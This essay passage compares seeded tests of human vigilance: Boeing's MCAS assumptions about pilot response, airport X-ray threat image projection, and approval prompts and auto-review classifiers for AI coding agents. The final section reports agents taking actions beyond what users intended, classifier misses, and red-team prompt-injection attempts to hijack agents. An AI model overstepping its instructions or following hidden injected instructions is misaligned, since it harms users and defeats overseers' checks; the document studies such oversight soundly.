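Boeing used the same assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance. The guidance called for "immediate action", but the NTSB does not report a limit in seconds. In effect, Boeing relied on quick human responses to justify less demanding requirements for the software.

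Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning beside them and the nose dropping, and could feel the extra force on the control column. The tests covered the full movement that MCAS could command. After Boeing decided in March 2016 to revise how MCAS worked at low speeds, pilots reassessed the hazard in a motion simulator, and its classification did not change.

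What Boeing did not simulate was the faulty sensor. It told the NTSB that the test was about how pilots responded to the movement, whatever had caused it. But the same false reading that activated MCAS also produced other alerts, which were missing from the test:

- a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall;
- a message that the two sides' airspeed readings disagreed (IAS DISAGREE);
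- a message that their altitude readings disagreed (ALT DISAGREE).

All three alerts appeared on both accident flights. The Ethiopian crew also received a general caution alert. None of the alerts the NTSB lists identified the underlying problem, a disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors.

These alerts sounded on time, so they did not fail in the usual sense, but they competed for the pilots' attention and pointed to different procedures. Boeing's test presented a single, clear problem and measured something like s in the earlier formula, an attentive operator's chance of success. The faulty sensor caused that problem but probably also lowered s by giving the pilots several other problems to consider.

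### How the crews responded

A different crew had flown the faulty Lion Air aircraft with the same problem on one flight before the accident. The flight data show three responses that can be compared.

| Flight | First unwanted movement | First correction with the trim switches | Use of the cutout switches | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | 10 seconds | Time not reported | After several movements | Landed safely |
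| Lion Air 610 | 10 seconds | Time not reported | None reported | Crashed |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | 9 seconds | About 3 seconds after the movement ended | After the second movement | Crashed |

The Ethiopian captain therefore began correcting the stabiliser about 12 seconds after it started moving, though he may have been pulling on the control column before then. His first correction was partial. The NTSB gives no comparable time for either Lion Air crew and does not say how long each crew took to identify the problem.

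The Lion Air 610 crew repeatedly countered MCAS. After it pushed the nose down a second time, they extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which prevented MCAS from operating. Once they retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement, the last few only partly, but did not stop the cycle.

### Could trained pilots have recovered?

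Boeing maintained that pilots would recognise repeated nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a failure they already had a procedure for. The procedure required them to hold the control column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, use the cutout switches, and adjust the stabiliser by hand.

The previous Lion Air flight is good evidence that this could work. The captain turned the motor off with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return, and turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists, including the one for a runaway stabiliser, and flew the rest of the way using manual trim.

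But this crew did not behave as Boeing had assumed either. They used the cutout switches only after several unwanted movements, and the danger returned when they restored power to the motor, even briefly. Their success shows that a crew could recover, but not that crews would normally do so immediately.

The movements were probably harder to recognise because they were intermittent. Boeing expected pilots to identify continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But with a faulty sensor, MCAS stopped when the pilots used their trim switches and started again five seconds later, so each correction seemed to work for a moment.

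The Ethiopian accident is a harder test of Boeing's position. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA had ordered an expanded procedure for the MAX. It described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and included instructions to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and apparently used them soon after the second movement.

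The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to hold it level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the motor was back on. MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later, and the nose dropped.

If the crew restored the power, they departed from the FAA's instruction, which partly supports those who blame the pilots. But knowing which switches to use was not enough to save the flight, because the crew also needed to correct the stabiliser, either electrically before using the cutout switches or by hand afterwards. The NTSB report does not explain why they restored the power or whether they first tried to trim by hand.

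Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would recover. If 95 percent of crews responded as Boeing assumed, the chance that three independently chosen crews would all fail to do so would be about 1 in 8,000. That figure overstates the evidence against the assumption, because investigators examined these flights only after the crashes, and a crew that dealt with the same fault at once might have attracted little attention. Still, none of the three known crews responded as Boeing had assumed, not even the one that landed safely.

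Robert Sumwalt, then chairman of the NTSB, said that neither accident crew had responded as Boeing and the FAA expected. He also stressed that the agency's report did not analyse the pilots' actions, so it cannot be used to judge how much blame they deserve. A safety assessment still has to account for what ordinary crews are likely to do, whether or not they are at fault.

### What regulators asked manufacturers to show

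US rules in 2019 already covered part of this problem. They required alerts to help the crew identify a fault and decide what to do, even when several alerts appeared together. Manufacturers' safety analyses also had to consider what warnings the crew would receive and what the crew would need to do.

FAA guidance from 1988 let manufacturers assume that pilots would respond correctly, provided, among other conditions, that the manufacturers had designed the controls and warnings to minimise mistakes. The NTSB found that the FAA gave no clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. In a joint 2002 study, the FAA and industry had warned that there was no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors when using a particular design.

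In September 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. The most important for testing were that manufacturers should:

- consider every alert a fault could produce when they assume an immediate and correct response;
- change the design, procedures or training where pilots might respond differently;
- use validated methods to check their assumptions about pilots, once the FAA had developed them.

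The first two applied to other airliners as well as the MAX. The NTSB also wanted aircraft to have diagnostic tools that show pilots which action to take first. It compared the MAX accidents with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which a series of failure messages did not help the crew identify blocked airspeed sensors.

Boeing had by then developed an MCAS update with additional protections and was revising its procedures and training. The House Transportation Committee's *Preliminary Investigative Findings* (March 2020) said that committee members were considering legislation to improve aircraft certification and FAA oversight. The NTSB's recommendations were not binding, and neither they nor the committee's findings establish what US law or FAA guidance in 2026 requires manufacturers to show about pilot response.

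Before releasing the MAX, Boeing ran simulator tests in which attentive pilots saw clear signs of a stabiliser problem, but it left out the competing alerts. The NTSB does not describe any test with inattentive pilots. It is unclear whether McDonnell Douglas tested MD-80 crews in any of the four conditions before release. In a ground test after the Madrid crash, investigators cut power to the R2-5 relay on a similar aircraft and advanced the throttles with the flaps and slats wrongly set. The takeoff warning stayed silent, and the only abnormal sign in the cockpit was a hot temperature probe. The test showed how easily a failed alert could go unnoticed. Because the participants were attentive and knew about the fault, it did not show how often an ordinary crew would catch the wrong setting without the warning.

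## Airport X-ray screeners tested with false threats

Many airports test whether screeners notice threats by adding false weapons and bombs to the X-ray images they inspect during ordinary work, a technique called threat image projection (TIP). TIP is a seeded test, in which someone plants a known fault or false threat in normal work to see whether the operator catches it. Pilots can test a takeoff warning before each flight, but that test doesn't show whether they would notice a wrong setting themselves.

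### How the insertions work

In 2000 the FAA was about to introduce TIP at US checkpoints. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the system would insert false threats throughout a screener's shift and record the responses. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), describe how it worked at a European airport:

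1. The screener logs in at the X-ray machine, so the system can record the results for each person.
2. The system randomly picks a bag and adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item. At this airport it did so for 2.9 percent of bags, or about one in 34.
3. If the screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button, and the system immediately tells her whether it had inserted one.
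4. If it had, she inspects the image again without the insertion, because the bag could still contain a real threat. If it had not, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives.
5. The system records each insertion as a hit or a miss. Airports often total the results every six months.

Screeners are scored by hit rate, the share of inserted threat images they detect. Under EU rules, screeners who score below a minimum must take extra training and pass an image test before resuming screening. Supervisors can change how often the images appear, how long screeners have to decide, and which threats the library contains, according to the manufacturer Rapiscan. Hit rates from different airports may therefore not be comparable.

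The scanners that Buser and colleagues studied did not detect explosives automatically, so screeners had no alerts to help them. In the earlier formula, d is therefore zero and the share of threats caught is a·s, the chance that a screener is paying attention multiplied by the chance that she then recognises the threat. TIP measures only this product, so it records a miss both when a screener is daydreaming and when she looks at a threat but does not recognise it. The airport limited inattention from long spells at the screen by moving screeners to another position about every 20 minutes, before the half-hour point at which the performance of Mackworth's participants began to decline.

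### Why people miss rare threats

Real threats are much rarer than the false ones TIP inserts. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) put the frequency of real threats in airport baggage well below 1 percent.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed in the laboratory that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Twelve people searched for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did. They were also much quicker to decide correctly that an image contained no tool when tools were rare. In a second test, which mixed common and rare kinds of tool, they missed 11 percent of the most common kind, 25 percent of a rarer kind and 52 percent of the rarest.

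In 2007 Wolfe's group repeated the comparison with realistic X-ray images of bags. Observers missed 20 percent of targets when half the bags contained one, and 46 percent when only 2 percent did. Some of these misses may be hasty answers, because psychologists have found that observers can catch such mistakes when allowed to correct their last response.

Those observers were not professionals, but *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) tested recruits of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs security at US airports. According to Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners inspected five sets of bags, and only the fourth contained many threats. They did better on that set, and some of the improvement carried over to the fifth, when threats were rare again.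 This suggests that training does not remove the prevalence effect, although experienced screeners might respond differently.

Evidence from experienced professionals comes from medicine. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 breast scans showing cancer and 50 without it to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers than six radiologists did when they later reviewed all 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. Adding the scans slowly was a strength of the experiment because it kept cancer from becoming noticeably more common in the radiologists' daily work.

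### Do the insertions make screeners better?

TIP is meant to improve detection as well as measure it, by showing screeners threats more often and giving them feedback. The laboratory evidence for this is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing misses, including slowing responses and having two people search together. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

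*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) tested something closer to TIP. People searched for a rare letter T among Ls, and the experimenters inserted known targets into the task and gave feedback after each response. This reduced misses. But when people searched for two different rare letters, the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared among the inserted targets.

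This is a serious limit for airport security, because an attacker can choose a weapon that the TIP library does not contain. A screener who regularly sees false pistols may get better at finding pistols, while unfamiliar bombs remain as rare as before. The difference would not show in her score. The higher frequency is a smaller flaw in the test for threats that resemble the insertions, because the insertions continue all year and she would also encounter a real pistol under those conditions.

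### Does the score predict the detection of real threats?

Screeners can sometimes tell that an image is false. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 professional screeners rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. The screeners judged 34 percent of the images unrealistic, including 65 percent of those where the threat lay among loose items in a tray but only 8 percent of those where it was in a bag. In some of the unrealistic images, the inserted item seemed to pass through another object. In others, it lay where no terrorist would hide it, as with a gun on top of a small purse.

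A screener who spots such an image can score a hit without recognising a weapon. The 34 percent figure probably overstates how often this happens, because the raters had an hour's introduction to the flaws and could take their time. When asked only whether the inserted item looked artificial, they said yes for 14 percent of the images. Screeners may also remember particular images. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, each of the two libraries held about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them each year.

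Buser and colleagues compared screeners' TIP scores with their results in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to get real prohibited items through in their baggage. Screeners whose TIP scores were one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of catching a real item, which would turn a 79 percent chance into about 85 percent. An earlier comparison by Mitroff and colleagues in 2017 found a modest correlation in one dataset and none in another.

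However, the TIP scores overstated how well screeners detected real items. Screeners caught 79 percent of the real items, while their average TIP hit rate rose over the four years to around 90 percent. Compared with that final rate, they missed about twice as large a share of real items as of false ones. TIP seems useful for ranking screeners and tracking changes over time, but a score of 90 percent does not mean a 90 percent chance of stopping a bomb.

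The score also leaves out false alarms. A screener who pressed the button for every bag would have a perfect hit rate. The system counted rejected bags, but many of those contained oversized liquids or electronics that passengers should have taken out, so the researchers could not calculate a false alarm rate. Without one, they could not separate sensitivity from the criterion, the two quantities that vigilance researchers use.

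TIP could also create a small risk. If the only threats screeners see are ones the system has inserted, they may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it inserted nothing. Buser and colleagues recommend frequent covert tests partly for this reason, since screeners then have to expect real items too.

### How many insertions a score needs

Suppose a screener misses 10 percent of insertions, and the airport wants to estimate this rate to within 3 percentage points either way, with 95 percent confidence. The usual approximation is

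n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Here n is the number of insertions, p is the miss rate, m is the margin, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95 percent confidence. For a miss rate of 10 percent and a margin of 3 percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.03², or about 385 insertions. If false threats are inserted in 2.9 percent of bags, the screener would have to inspect roughly 13,300 bags.

The average screener in Buser and colleagues' data met 345 insertions in six months, enough for a margin of error of about 3.2 points. A margin of 5 points would need 139 insertions, and a margin of 1 point would need 3,458, or about five years of work. The calculation assumes that every insertion is equally hard and that the screener's ability stays the same, but neither assumption is quite true.

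Ranking screeners is a different problem because it depends on how much they differ from one another. Buser and colleagues measured this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score affects someone's job. Reaching that level took 214 insertions per screener on average, but in the last six months it took 324, and 82 percent of screeners had seen fewer than that. Scores had bunched together as hit rates rose, so even a precise score was less useful for telling who was better. They suggest replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate approaches 90 percent.

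Covert tests don't use artificial images, but they are much rarer. Screeners in the comparison averaged 2.5 covert tests each over four years, which is enough to judge an airport's performance but not an individual screener's.

### Covert tests in the United States

The US government has published much less about its own covert tests. An early exception was *Undercover GAO Investigation Exposes Vulnerabilities in Airport Security*. It disclosed that investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, had carried liquids and other materials for a bomb through checkpoints undetected.

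Most later results come from the inspector general's office of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS OIG). In testimony about its 2015 checkpoint tests, the office described failures of technology, procedures and people that were consistent across every airport, with "layers of security simply missing" (DHS OIG, 2015). Tests in 2017 found weaknesses in the same three areas, but the office classified or restricted the details (DHS OIG, 2017).

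Screening of checked baggage was no better. DHS OIG (2019) told Congress that it had not improved between the office's 2009 report and its later tests, although the TSA had spent $540 million on equipment and $11 million on training. DHS OIG's *Vulnerabilities Continue to Exist in TSA's Checked Baggage Screening* (2022) again reported problems with screeners, procedures and equipment, but gave no failure rate.

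The publicly reported failure rates come from leaks. Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help* repeats the figure for 2015, 95 percent of dangerous items missed. International Airport Review attributes the 2017 figure, about 80 percent, to a source who spoke to ABC News. Officials have not confirmed either number, but they did not dispute that the results were bad. The inspector general, John Roth, said that the TSA's own tests had produced similar results, according to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

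The leaked 95 percent and the European airport's 21 percent don't show that American screeners are far worse, because the US inspectors tested the whole checkpoint. A failure might have been caused by a machine or a procedure rather than the person at the screen. Outsiders also don't know how many tests the inspectors ran or how well they hid the items, so they can't calculate how often screeners alone would fail.

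Access to the latest results is even more restricted. DHS OIG issued a report on new checkpoint tests on 1 November 2025, and CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026) found that the department had classified a key finding as Top Secret and limited access to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership. Investigators had questioned whether the scanners could find threats in footwear well enough to let passengers keep their shoes on. By March 2026, the TSA had not given its required response.

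GAO (2019) observed the TSA's own covert tests at five airports and reported that the agency's new process for addressing weaknesses found by covert tests had not yet resolved any. A bill Representative Crane introduced in the House of Representatives (2025) would require the TSA to run covert tests that can produce statistically valid data.

### When the scanner also looks for bombs

Some newer scanners search each image for explosives and mark suspicious areas. The screener must then decide whether a marked area is dangerous and find anything the scanner has missed. The mark works as an alert, and a bomb without a mark is an alert failure.

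The complacency experiments suggest that screeners will be worse at finding the bombs a detector misses if the detector is usually right. Suppose the detector marks 90 percent of bombs, and a screener catches 95 percent of the marked ones but only half of the unmarked ones. Her overall detection rate of 90.5 percent would look respectable and hide how often she misses bombs that the detector didn't mark.

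TIP could measure this directly if airports inserted false bombs both with and without a mark and scored the two groups separately. If every inserted bomb carried a mark, the airport would see only the 95 percent. Researchers have studied screeners working with automation, for example in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, but neither the European TIP data nor the US summaries include a catch rate for items an automatic detector missed. Buser and colleagues excluded the new screening systems their airport was trying out.

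Inserting false threats is harder still with computed tomography (CT) scanners, which produce three-dimensional images that the screener can rotate. A false bomb must look plausible from every angle. Researchers have been developing ways to do this, but older scanners will remain in use for a long time. A4A's *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026), given to Congress by the US airline association, cites a TSA estimate that at current funding CT will not reach every checkpoint until fiscal year 2049.

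The certification test that European screeners must pass before they start work covers attentive operators. In 2000, the FAA also planned a laboratory check of whether false images were as realistic as real threats (Monichetti and Snyder, 2000, *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation*). TIP and covert tests reach working screeners whether or not they are paying attention, so the results mix attentive and inattentive operators. Scanners without automatic detection have no alert that could fail. For scanners with it, the public record does not show whether manufacturers or airports tested screeners in any of the four conditions before introducing the scanners, or whether airports now test screeners on threats the detector does not mark.

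## Approval prompts in AI coding agents

A developer supervising a coding agent has a job much like an airport screener's. She reviews a long series of mostly harmless requests and has to stop the rare dangerous one, often while doing other work.

### How an agent asks for permission

A coding agent combines a language model with tools for reading and editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug. The model chooses an action, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. The loop ends when the agent finishes or asks the user a question, or when the user interrupts it.

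The finished code does not show everything the agent did. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that an agent can delete data by running a command, or expose secrets by reading a file, without leaving any trace in the code.

An approval prompt pauses a coding agent before it takes an action. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask for approval by default before every file edit and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user sees the proposed command and can approve it, refuse it, or approve it and tell the agent not to ask again.

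The prompt shows the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a Python setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Users can usually choose how often the agent asks for approval. The table compares Claude Code, as described in Anthropic's *permission modes*, with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

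| Arrangement | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about most actions | Manual mode asks before most edits, commands and network access | "Untrusted" asks before any command outside a trusted set |
| Allow some actions in advance | The user's rules approve chosen commands, and another mode approves edits in the project folder | "On-request" lets the agent work inside a sandbox and asks before it goes further |
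| Let software answer | In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions | In Auto-review, a second agent answers the requests |
| Stop asking | Bypass mode skips almost all prompts | "Never" with full access removes both the prompts and the sandbox |

A sandbox is a technical boundary that limits what the agent can do, such as which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. It works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Claude Code also has a plan mode, in which the agent investigates a task, proposes a plan, and normally cannot edit the code until the user approves the plan.

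### What approval rates can show

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97 percent by August 2026 and cites it as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

An approval rate alone doesn't show whether users review requests carefully, because the correct rate depends on how many requests deserve a refusal. If one request in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of requests, and someone who approved them all without reading would approve 100 percent. Real users also refuse harmless commands because they have changed their minds or prefer another approach, so they could approve fewer than 99 percent of requests and still miss every harmful one.

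A high approval rate is compatible with good detection. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests inside the company. In a separate test, it refused 90.3 percent of invented cases in which agents overstepped their instructions.

Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans they see but only 3 percent of individual requests. This suggests that they push back when they have something readable to judge, though they may reject a plan only because they want a different design.

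### How users avoid the prompts

Many users reduce the number of approval requests they see. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule approving some commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any program written in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

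Experience seems to encourage full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

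Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but interruptions are an imperfect measure of how closely users are watching. Only 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting is also too late if the agent has already deleted something. And people who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start.

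In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or connecting to outside services. Of these users, 64 percent said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share was lowest for reading passwords and other sensitive files, at 21 percent.

Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not reliably careful about approving its actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing the risks did not seem to help either. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 percent of those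 who did not. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

These are volunteers' accounts of their own habits, and the researchers discarded most of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast. Approving without close review can also be sensible when an action is harmless, but that doesn't easily explain the answers about sensitive files.

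Developers may approve prompts out of habit rather than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners stopped reading the information in prompts because they were tired, short of time or overloaded. A developer who approves the same kind of command fifty times may have decided that it is safe, or may only want to finish. To find out which, testers have to plant a request that should be refused.

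### A dangerous command among the prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment that used a seeded test, like the false threats inserted into airport X-ray images. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

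According to Anthropic's figures, only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to the classifier that auto mode uses to allow or block actions. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

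On these numbers, adding a human check to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0 percent to only 89.6 percent. The testers refused 5 percent of the commands the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. The two checks were therefore not independent, perhaps because some harmless-looking commands were hard for both to catch. Multiplying their separate miss rates would overstate the safety of the combination.

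Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This looks like habituation, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing. If it did not, the later group may have included more people who clicked quickly, because they were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

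The result is much worse than in Wolfe's laboratory searches for rare tools, but Wolfe's participants knew what they were looking for, while Anthropic's had a coding task to finish. In the earlier formula, an approval prompt has a d close to 1 because it appears on time before nearly every risky action. It also appears before many safe actions, so it barely helps the user know when to pay attention. Like the reminders that drivers dismissed by nudging the steering wheel, it requires a small physical response that people can give without thinking.

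The 13.6 percent figure may not apply to ordinary developers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted the files. People guarding their own work might read more carefully, although they might also be busier. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, which it published in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default. The article does not report how many safe commands the testers refused, so readers cannot separate the testers' ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones from their general tendency to approve. Even if developers working on their own code caught four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would miss almost half.

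### When the mistake is in the work itself

A user may also approve every action correctly and then accept faulty code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tracked the gaze, heart activity and interface use of 36 people as they completed Python programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks. In others it had a defect that either passed the automatic checks or made them fail visibly.

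Participants readily identified the faulty code when the checks failed. When the checks passed, they often missed the defect and were highly confident anyway. Some made only generic checks of their own that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

The automatic checks act as an alert, so the experiment compares a working alert with a failed one. Its results are a reason to also test safeguards with errors that trigger no alert. The participants were active and under observation, so looking away from the screen is unlikely to explain most of the misses. They looked at the agent's work but did not examine the part that mattered.

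Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who said they often recognised such lapses only afterwards. One noticed when an AI cited an article that did not exist. Another gave an agent a task, did something else and came back only to inspect the result.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people supervising a web-browsing agent. In their first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of twelve attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. In the failed pizza order, the participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the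 basket, but the browser showed only two.

The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it. Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers did not consider meaningful, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A study of 12 people is too small to rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but it is a good reason to measure how many errors a new display helps people catch, as well as whether they like it or finish sooner.

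Giving reviewers a second AI's opinion may not solve the problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor issues but no more of the serious ones, and saved them no time.

### One company's code reviews

Companies usually have a further human safeguard, in which a developer submits a change as a pull request and a colleague reviews it before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer, and ten months later they had nearly done so.

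The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |

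If the growth in volume and the fall in coverage start from about the same time, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11). The typical reviewer still wrote about three commented reviews a month, but approved twice as many changes as before without commenting.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that the company merged stayed flat, and the share that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the extra code had many obvious faults, at least one of these measures should have worsened.

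The flat rates are much weaker evidence that reviewing still worked. A reviewer who stops reading and approves everything keeps the merge rate high. A reversal requires somebody to notice a fault and decide to undo the change, so subtle defects and security holes may not appear in the figures for a long time. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The measures also cannot show whether someone who approved a change silently read every line or none, and the 97 percent figure has the same problem.

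The company may have lost little by reviewing less, because AI tools caught the faults or because the code had few, or faults may have been accumulating. Planting known defects in a sample of pull requests would help show which was happening, but He and colleagues report no such test. The pattern also does not hold equally everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public pull requests from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written ones less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors may account for it.

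### The case for asking less often

Anthropic and OpenAI now offer automatic review in place of most prompts. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several Claude Code plans in August 2026 and later on the rest. Part of the argument for automatic review is that frequent prompts lead people to turn off protection altogether. Of 290 reports examined in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking, so a classifier would have given them a check they lacked. The paper attributes their choice partly to sessions with hundreds of prompts.

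Sandboxing removes the need for many approval prompts. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative count of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have prompted a user for approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

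Auto-review could make the remaining prompts easier to take seriously. If only the seven refused actions deserved attention, a person answering all 720 requests would find about one in every hundred worth stopping. With Auto-review, she would see three requests, all of which would deserve attention. The research on rare targets suggests that people would do much better with Auto-review, though Trębacz and colleagues did not test this.

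Anthropic also used a model to grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions.

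Another of Anthropic's tests provides only limited evidence about the classifier. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through instructions hidden in material the agent read. None succeeded in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the models themselves were resisting nearly all the attacks.

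### Objections to automatic approval

Clearly dangerous commands are an easy test for a classifier. Anthropic's earlier article describes a harder test, using 52 real actions by Claude Code that went beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17 percent of these, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

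Better danger detection would not fix this weakness, because only the user knows what she meant. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it advises against replacing careful human review with auto mode on high-stakes systems. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that an agent can respect every permission boundary and still do more than the user intended. A sandbox does not prevent unwanted changes inside it.

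*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a review by Michael and Roesner of 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial agents. They found that users often have to choose between repeated approval and automatic review they cannot inspect. With rules written in advance, a permission that was sensible for one task may not suit the next.

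The number of dangerous commands that get through also depends on how many are attempted, not only on the miss rate. In Anthropic's experiment, testers missed 86.4 percent of dangerous commands and the classifier missed 11 percent, about an eighth as many. If automatic approval led people to run agents so much more that dangerous attempts rose more than eightfold, more would get through in total. There is no evidence of an increase that large per user.

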